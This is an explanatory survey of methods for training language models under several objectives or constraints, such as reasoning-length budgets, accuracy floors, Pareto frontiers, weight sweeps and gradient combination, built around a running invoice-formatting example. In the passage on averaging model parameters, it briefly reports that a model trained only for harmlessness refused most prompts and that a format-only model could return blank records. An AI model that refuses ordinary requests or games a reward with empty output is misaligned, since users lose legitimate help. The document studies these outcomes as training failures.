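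With a target of 4,000 tokens, LEASH reduced a 1.5B model's average length on mathematics from 15,727 tokens to 5,873 and raised its accuracy from 33.1% to 33.9%. A constant multiplier of 0.1 gave an accuracy of 31.5% and an average length of 6,635 tokens. For a 4B model with a target of 8,000, the adaptive and constant multipliers gave almost identical results. Li and colleagues tried only one constant multiplier per target. As with LACONIC, average lengths in the mathematics tests exceeded the targets.

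Some methods do without an adaptive multiplier:

- *HMPO* (2026) rewards only correct answers that are shorter than a moving budget, and gives shorter ones more. A correct answer over the budget earns 0, the same as a wrong one.
- *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) sets the target at the median length of the correct answers in the group, so harder problems usually get a higher target. It puts most of the penalty on the reasoning steps that contribute least.
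- *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) gives the model several problems and one shared budget. Extra tokens cost nothing unless they leave too little room for another answer.

L1 remains useful if users want to choose the length themselves. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a larger system with L1's two rewards and five possible budgets, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. The team used the exact version first, to teach the model to control the length of its answers, and then the max version to shorten them where possible.

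### Minimising length subject to an accuracy floor

A company may know how accurate its model has to be but not how many tokens that takes. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, reverse LACONIC's problem for this case. Their method, PALU, gives each question its own length budget L and aims to

minimise L subject to R(L) ≥ C,

where R(L) is the model's accuracy on the question within that budget and C is the floor, which they set at 80%. The Lagrangian is L + λ(C − R(L)), so λ is now a price in tokens for missing accuracy.

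Gao and colleagues found a slowly changing λ impractical and replaced it with a switch. The model makes eight attempts at each question. The budget shrinks if the previous round's attempts reached the floor, and otherwise returns to the maximum of 16,000 tokens. The training software cuts off each attempt when it reaches the budget, so the reward needs no length term.

In the main experiment, each reduction equals the difference between the longest and median lengths of the correct answers. If seven of eight attempts are correct, with a longest length of 3,000 tokens and a median of 1,800, the budget falls by 1,200 tokens. If only six attempts are correct in the next round, accuracy is 75% and the budget returns to 16,000 tokens.

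PALU raised the average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on five benchmarks from 48.6% to 56.2% and cut the average length from 10,280 tokens to 3,537. LACONIC, trained from the same model with a budget of 1,500, reduced accuracy on four benchmarks from 46.7% to 44.6% and used 2,914 tokens. The two results are hard to compare because the training differed. PALU trained for 6,400 updates and about 1,100 GPU hours, and much of its accuracy gain may come from the reinforcement learning itself. The main comparison doesn't include a plain GRPO run, which could show whether it does.

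The 80% floor also does not guarantee accuracy. The trained model solved 40% of AIME problems, and on a question it usually fails, the floor only stops the budget from shrinking.

PALU relies on correct answers varying in length. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that if all correct answers were the same length, reducing the budget by one token could take accuracy from 100% to zero. In the models they checked, the longest correct answers were two to three times as long as the shortest.

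### A multiplier for each example

PALU adapts the budget to each question. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) keeps the same limit for every training example but gives each example its own multiplier. The penalty grows for an example that keeps breaking the limit, while one that meets it easily gets little or no penalty. A single multiplier for the average would penalise both equally.

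Some examples may be mislabelled or impossible to satisfy, and their multipliers could grow very large. An optional extension therefore lets the algorithm loosen the limit for individual examples, with a penalty that rises with the square of the change.

The table shows the average constraint value among the worst 5% of test examples. Lower is better, and the scales differ between tasks.

| Task | Fixed penalty | Limit on the average | Limit on each example |
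|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking passages | 105 | 120 | 2.4 |
| Tool calling | 16 | 18 | 9.4 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

In the ranking task, neither a stricter average limit nor a larger fixed penalty eliminated the large violations. Following the advice to train to a stricter threshold may therefore lower the overall violation rate without improving the worst cases.

Hounie and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. Their one task involving length trained a model to prefer shorter passages when searching, so it didn't test limits on the length of answers. Their constraints apply to the scores or probabilities a model assigns to given texts. The training software can calculate these exactly, whereas the length of a sampled answer varies between attempts. A separate multiplier for each invoice could limit the average length of answers for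 that invoice, but the algorithm would have to estimate that average from a few samples. A single answer could also still be too long.

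## Tracing the trade-off frontier with reward weights

A self-adjusting multiplier produces one model, suited to one limit. A company that has not yet chosen a limit may want to see what it would give up under different limits. The usual way is to train the model several times with different fixed reward weights and compare the results. Li, Qian and colleagues did this in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026), using a 1.5-billion-parameter model that solves mathematics problems and can run Python code as a tool. They wanted correct answers with few tool calls, and trained the model with five pairs of weights.

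| Weight on accuracy | Weight on efficiency | Accuracy on MATH500 | Tool calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 71.5% | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 78.2% | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 79.2% | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 80.0% | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 78.7% | 1.1 |

We approximate the frontier by discarding every run that another run dominates. The fourth run dominates two others, since it was more accurate than the third with the same number of calls and more accurate than the fifth with fewer calls. Among the three remaining runs, accuracy falls by 1.8 points when calls drop from 0.9 to 0.8 and by 6.7 points when they drop from 0.8 to 0.6, so the same reduction in calls loses more accuracy when there are fewer calls to begin with.

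In the last run, accuracy fell by 1.3 points, or six or seven problems out of 500, even though its weight was higher. This could not happen if training always found the best policy for the weighted sum, so the drop may be noise.

### A point that no weight selects

Suppose the invoice model can learn a third behaviour, C, which gets the content right 89% of the time and breaks the format 5% of the time.

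| | Content right | Format broken |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour A | 95% | 20% |
| Behaviour B | 88% | 0% |
| Behaviour C | 89% | 5% |

None of the three dominates another, so all three are Pareto-optimal among single behaviours. But C is not the best of the three at any penalty weight, because it beats B only when λ is below 0.2 (0.89 − 0.05λ > 0.88) and beats A only when λ is above 0.4 (0.89 − 0.05λ > 0.95 − 0.20λ). Under a 5% limit, C is the best of the three, because A exceeds the limit and B is less accurate.

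On a graph of accuracy against violations, the straight line from B to A passes through 89.75% accuracy at 5% violations, and C lies below it. Maximising a weighted sum is like lowering a ruler at a fixed slope until it touches a point. Whatever its slope, the ruler touches A or B before C.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) defines a convex coverage set as a set of policies that includes an optimal policy for every possible weighting. In this example, A and B form such a set, while the Pareto frontier also includes C. The survey illustrates the difference with a mining company that can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies two clients, although no pair of prices makes it the most valuable.

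A non-linear score can select such a point. The Tchebycheff score is a policy's largest weighted shortfall from an ideal policy, here one with 95% accuracy and no violations. With equal weights of 0.5, the score is 10 points for A, 3.5 for B and 3 for C, so C is selected because its shortfall is smallest. However, the score has to be calculated from averages over many records. Calculating it for each record and then averaging gives a different result, so GRPO could not simply use it as the reward for a response.

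### When mixing is possible

Using A on a quarter of the invoices and B on the rest gives 89.75% accuracy, which is higher than C's, at the same violation rate. Using A on one invoice in seven matches C's accuracy with 2.9% violations, so C is worth using only if the company can't mix A and B. More generally, *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes that a convex coverage set is enough to construct the whole frontier if policies may be random.

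The simplest way to mix is to run both models and send each invoice to one of them at random. Choosing the model by invoice number would have much the same effect, and a given invoice would always go to the same model. A single model can also mix if it has learned to choose between the behaviours and the software samples its tokens at random. If the software always takes the most probable token, the model will follow the more likely behaviour every time on a given type of invoice.

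Mixing is less useful if the property matters in each case, not just on average. If the mining company makes only one trip and picks a site by tossing a coin, one client gets nothing. Valid JSON doesn't have this problem, because choosing randomly between A and B gives each invoice the same 5% average risk as C.

### Measuring a frontier with one number

Researchers often compare frontiers by their hypervolume, which is an area when there are two objectives. They choose a poor outcome as a reference point and measure the region of outcomes that are better than the reference point but no better than at least one point on the frontier.

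For the invoice model, the reference point is 80% accuracy and 70% valid records. B is 8 points above this point on accuracy and 30 on validity, so it covers an area of 8 × 30 = 240. A covers 15 × 10 = 150, of which 80 overlaps with B's area, so together they cover 310. Adding C raises the total by 15, compared with 26.25 for adding the mixture with 5% violations instead.

The choice of reference point can change the ranking. B alone covers more than A alone in this calculation, but if the reference point has no valid records, A covers 1,200 and B covers 800. *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (2022) also warns that, with many objectives, adding or removing one point can change the hypervolume drastically. It therefore reports a second measure, the largest amount by which any point on the true frontier beats the closest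 point found. That measure requires a good estimate of the true frontier, which is rarely available for language models.

### Why even weights give uneven points

Evenly spaced weights rarely produce evenly spaced results. In the earlier example with a continuous trade-off, where accuracy is 0.88 + 0.1√v at violation rate v, the best violation rate at weight λ is 0.0025/λ². Weights of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give violation rates of 4%, 1%, 0.44% and 0.25%. Three of the four models are almost the same, and none has a violation rate between 5% and 20%. To get rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, the company would need weights of about 0.22, 0.16, 0.13 and 0.11.

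Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, compare the weight to a dial that moves a point along the frontier at an uneven speed. Let one objective have weight w and the other 1 − w. When the model makes a single choice and has a drift penalty of strength β, the speed is

v(w) = √((1 − w)² + w²) · Var(R₁ − R₂) / β,

where R₁ and R₂ are the two rewards and the variance is over the options the model picks. The point moves fastest when the model is undecided between options that favour different objectives. Once it nearly always picks the same option, the variance is close to zero and further changes in the weight do little. This could also help explain why halving a length weight barely changed the results in the GDPO experiments (see "Adding a format reward to a correctness reward in tool calling").

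SURF corrects for the speed. Let Φ(w) be the share of the frontier's length that the point has covered when the weight reaches w. To divide the frontier into N equal parts, the designer should use the weights

wₙ = Φ⁻¹(n/N), for n = 0, 1, …, N.

Since Φ is usually unknown, the algorithm estimates it during training:

1. Start with evenly spaced weights and train a model at each one for a limited number of steps.
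2. Measure both objectives for every model, and add up the straight-line distances between neighbouring results to estimate Φ.
3. Blend this estimate with the previous one, giving the new estimate a share α, which was 0.3 in the main experiments.
4. Read off new weights, continue training each model at its new weight, and return to step 2.

For example, suppose the models at weights 0, 0.5 and 1 are 1 unit and 3 units apart. The halfway point along the frontier is 2 units from the start. With straight-line interpolation, its weight would be 0.67. Blending with the initial assumption of even speed moves the middle weight only to 0.57, so one noisy measurement can't move it too far. (SURF itself interpolates with a smooth curve.)

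Jiang and colleagues prove that, for two objectives, the error in Φ falls to a floor proportional to 1/N². The proof assumes that a change of variables makes the problem strongly convex, in which case each Pareto-optimal point can be reached with some weight. A drift penalty can provide this strong convexity when the policy is unrestricted and visits every state often enough. SURF therefore improves the spacing but doesn't help a weighted sum reach points where the frontier curves inward. On two test frontiers that curve inward, Jiang and colleagues found only the two endpoints with evenly spaced linear weights, but 16 distinct points with Tchebycheff scores.

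The tests of SURF used three simulated tasks and one language task. In the simulations, a submarine traded treasure against travel time, an agent divided its time between fishing and collecting wood, and an underpowered car had to climb a hill quickly with little use of one control. In the language task, Qwen2.5-0.5B summarised Reddit posts, with one reward model for quality and another for faithfulness to the facts. The gap ratio is the longest distance between neighbouring points divided by the shortest, so 1 is ideal. The hypervolume scale differs between rows.

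| Task | Hypervolume, even weights | Hypervolume, SURF | Gap ratio, even weights | Gap ratio, SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure | 1.83 | 3.87 | 17.16 | 1.45 |
| Fishing and wood | 2.40 | 2.39 | 1.75 | 1.12 |
| Car | 0.89 | 1.11 | 74.96 | 3.75 |
| Summaries | 3.76 | 4.03 | 5.89 | 2.93 |

SURF made the spacing more even on every task, but it increased the hypervolume substantially only where even weights had left large gaps. For the summaries, both methods used six weights and the same amount of training per weight. The 7% gain in hypervolume is smaller than the standard deviation across the ten test batches of 64 prompts. Those prompts came from the training data, and the standard deviation doesn't measure variation between training runs.

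A company may not want even spacing, either. Distance along the frontier depends on the units of each axis, and a company with a 5% limit on violations would rather have several models near 5% than models spread evenly along the frontier. SURF can target chosen positions, but it defines them as shares of the frontier's length, not as violation rates.

### Sweeping the threshold

The company can specify violation rates directly by training once per threshold. Limits of 0%, 5% and 20% select behaviours B, C and A respectively, so a sweep of thresholds can find a point in a dent in the frontier. The company also controls how the points are spaced along the violation axis.

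A primal-dual method still maximises a weighted reward at each moment, so it would swing between A and B and never settle on C. A quadratic penalty avoids this. With a coefficient of 10, a 5% limit and no multiplier, A scores 0.95 − 5 × 0.15² = 0.8375, B scores 0.88, and C scores highest at 0.89.

Sweeping thresholds takes a lot of computation when there are many objectives. Ten possible limits on each of eight constraints would give 100 million combinations. *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces C-MORL, an algorithm that avoids such a grid. It first trains a few policies with fixed weights, then picks the ones with the most empty space around them on the frontier. From each of these, it improves one objective at a time while keeping every other objective above a floor. A logarithmic barrier, which grows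 steeply near the floor, enforces the constraints.

C-MORL achieved the highest hypervolume on all ten test tasks, which included simulated robots, games and building heating, with up to nine objectives. Liu and colleagues report gains of up to 35%, but in their tables the largest lead over the next-best method is 18%, on a hopping robot with three objectives. On a running robot with two objectives, the lead is 1%.

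The floors would be too loose for an output contract. Each floor is a fixed share of the objective's latest value, and a share of 0.9 worked best in one test. At that share, a model that produces 95% valid records could fall to 85.5% in one step and lower in the next. The invoice company would have to replace this moving floor with a fixed one at 95%.

### Interpolating between trained models

Training once per weight or threshold is costly for a large model. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed training once per objective instead. Starting from the same model, they trained one copy on each reward and then averaged the copies' parameters:

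θ = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂.

Each value of λ gives a new model without further training. The method depends on the averaged model scoring at least as well on each reward as the average of the two copies' scores, weighted by the same λ. There is no general reason for this to hold for a neural network, but Rame and colleagues argue that it tends to hold after fine-tuning because both copies stay close to the model they started from.

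They tested the idea on LLaMA-7B, with one reward for complete summaries and another for factual ones. They measured the area between each frontier and an ideal point, so smaller is better. Averaging, which needed only two training runs, did nearly as well as a full sweep with one run per weight. The area was 0.367 with averaging and 0.340 with the sweep for news articles, and 1.176 and 1.186 for Reddit posts.

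Averaging did less well in later tests. In the *SURF* summary experiment, it had a hypervolume of 0.75, compared with 3.76 for evenly spaced weights. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B to be helpful and harmless, and the frontier from one run per weight completely dominated the one from averaging. A likely reason is that their two specialised models had moved far apart, as the one trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts.

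An invoice model trained only on format could similarly learn to return blank records. Averaging its parameters with those of a model trained only on content produces a third model, unlike using each model on some of the invoices. The company would have to test the third model's violation rate from scratch.

### Combining gradients

Another group of methods changes how each update combines the objectives. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) calculates a gradient for each objective and finds their shortest weighted average. If its length is zero, no small change to the model improves every objective. Otherwise, the average is a direction that improves all of them.

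MGDA improves every objective at the same rate, even if one is nearly finished and another is far from it. Suppose two gradients are at right angles, with lengths 1 and 3. MGDA gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and both objectives improve by 0.9 per unit of step size. Li and colleagues' method, GAPO, first divides each gradient by its length. The weights are then equal, and the objectives improve by 0.5 and 1.5, so the objective with the larger gradient improves faster.

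Their experiment used the score models from Safe RLHF. The table gives the average scores on one of the two test sets.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 |

GAPO scored higher than Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Li and colleagues suspect that Safe RLHF hardly improved harmlessness because the original model was already close to the constraint's limit, so the multiplier soon fell. Constraints are supposed to work this way, and a stricter limit would have made the comparison fairer. But the multiplier's early fall would not explain why Safe RLHF was also less helpful.

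A variant called P-GAPO lets the user weight the scaled gradients, so it can trace a frontier with one run per weighting. It mostly did better than an ordinary weighted reward when the weight on helpfulness was 0.4 or 0.6, but slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. To save memory, the method uses gradients from the model's last layer only.

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) presents PAMA, a method designed for large models that avoids separate gradients. PAMA replaces negative advantages with zero and chooses the weighted average closest to zero. For a single response, this is the lowest of the resulting values. A record with advantages of 0.8 for content and 0.3 for format counts as 0.3, and a record that is below average on either counts as zero. This keeps good content from making up for a broken format, but the update also never directly lowers the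 probability of a malformed record.

He and Maghsudi tested PAMA on GPT-2 with positive sentiment and length as the objectives, on GPT-2 XL with humour and length, and on LLaMA-2 7B with harmlessness and length. In the training curves, PAMA generally reached higher rewards than MGDA's faster variant and a fixed weighted sum. He and Maghsudi give no final scores in the main text, and the weighted sum might have done better with different weights. PAMA is also designed to produce a single balanced model, so it doesn't trace a frontier or let the company choose a violation rate.

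### Ranking responses by dominance

ParetoPO, the method behind the five tool-calling runs, uses weights in its first stage and mostly replaces them with rankings in its second. The first stage multiplies the weighted reward by a factor that grows when new results increase the hypervolume. The second stage ranks the responses to each prompt. Responses that no other response dominates get rank 1, those that only rank-1 responses dominate get rank 2, and so on. A better rank always means a higher advantage, and the weights affect only the order of responses within a rank.

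The efficiency reward falls as the model's tool calls rise above the fewest used in any correct attempt found so far. The table compares ParetoPO with a method that rewards only accuracy and with OTC-GRPO, which also rewards efficiency. The accuracy-only method is ToRL for mathematics and Search-R1 for questions that need a search engine. Each cell gives accuracy, then tool calls.

| Test and model | Accuracy only | OTC-GRPO | ParetoPO |
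|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, 1.5B | 77.8%, 2.1 | 74.0%, 1.3 | 80.0%, 0.9 |
| MATH500, 7B | 82.2%, 2.2 | 81.0%, 1.5 | 84.6%, 1.2 |
| Natural Questions, 3B | 40.4%, 1.4 | 44.4%, 1.0 | 48.0%, 0.9 |
| Natural Questions, 7B | 39.9%, 1.7 | 44.4%, 1.0 | 50.1%, 0.9 |

ParetoPO was better on both objectives in all four rows, so the rival models were not on the frontier. Li and colleagues suggest that unnecessary tool calls add noise and make it harder to learn which steps helped. On the 2024 AIME contest, however, the 7B model trained with OTC-GRPO was as accurate as the one trained with ParetoPO and used slightly fewer calls.

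Dominance gives no objective priority over another, which doesn't suit a strict contract. If the invoice model writes one record with the right content but a stray comma that stops it from parsing, and another that parses but has the wrong total, neither dominates the other. Unless a third record gets both right, the two share rank 1, and only the weights separate them. A limit on format errors would give the format priority over the content.

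### Using a frontier to set a limit

When one objective is a contract, the frontier shows how much of the other objective must be given up to comply. If mixing is impossible, allowing 5% violations instead of none moves the company from B to C and gains one point of accuracy. Raising the limit from 5% to 20% gains six more points. The second step gains twice as much accuracy per added violation as the first, which is a reason to reconsider a 5% limit.

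The best point on the frontier depends on how harm grows with the number of rejected records (see "When a weighted reward can replace a constraint"). If every rejection does the same harm, the best choice is always A or B, so it doesn't matter if the company's sweep misses C. If the harm jumps once rejections pass 5%, C is the best single behaviour, and a sweep of weights would not have found it.

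Hypervolume can be misleading for the same reason, because it counts points the company can't use. With the reference point from before, A and B together cover 310, while B and C cover 265. But for a company with a 5% limit that can't mix, B and C are more useful, since they offer 89% accuracy instead of 88%. It is better to compare the highest accuracy each method reaches within the limit.

### How a curve can mislead

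A frontier for a language model is always an estimate. Rame and colleagues point out that the true frontier is unknown and depends on the training procedure, so a better algorithm or more data can move the whole curve. Random variation can also make a curve look better than it is. Suppose five models are trained with different random seeds, all have a true violation rate of 5%, and each is tested on 500 records. The lowest of the five measured rates will be about 3.9% on average. Keeping only the best run at each weight, or only the runs that no other run dominates, therefore favours lucky measurements. Hypervolume has a related bias because adding a point can raise it but never lower it, which gives a method with 20 runs an advantage over one with five.

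Undertraining shifts the curve in the opposite direction. With a fixed total of 1.5 million training steps, C-MORL's hypervolume on a two-objective hopping robot was 1.39 with six starting weights but 1.32 with eleven, because each policy got less training. Doubling the total with six weights raised it to 1.45. For an output contract, undertraining can also distort the slope. If a model under a heavy format penalty takes longer to learn the content, stopping every run early will exaggerate how much compliance reduces content quality.

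A curve may also be drawn without a sweep. In Li and colleagues' graphs of the ParetoPO frontier, each point is a checkpoint from a different stage of training, so the curve shows how a model's trade-off changed as it learned. An early checkpoint with few tool calls and low accuracy may be far below what a full run with a higher efficiency weight would achieve.

Closely spaced points don't prove that a sweep is good either. On a simulated humanoid, one of the methods compared with C-MORL had a near-perfect spacing score because its solutions were all alike, but its hypervolume was 42% lower than C-MORL's. The invoice company could guard against most of these errors by plotting every run, including the poor ones, and giving each weight the same number of seeds and enough training for its scores to level off.
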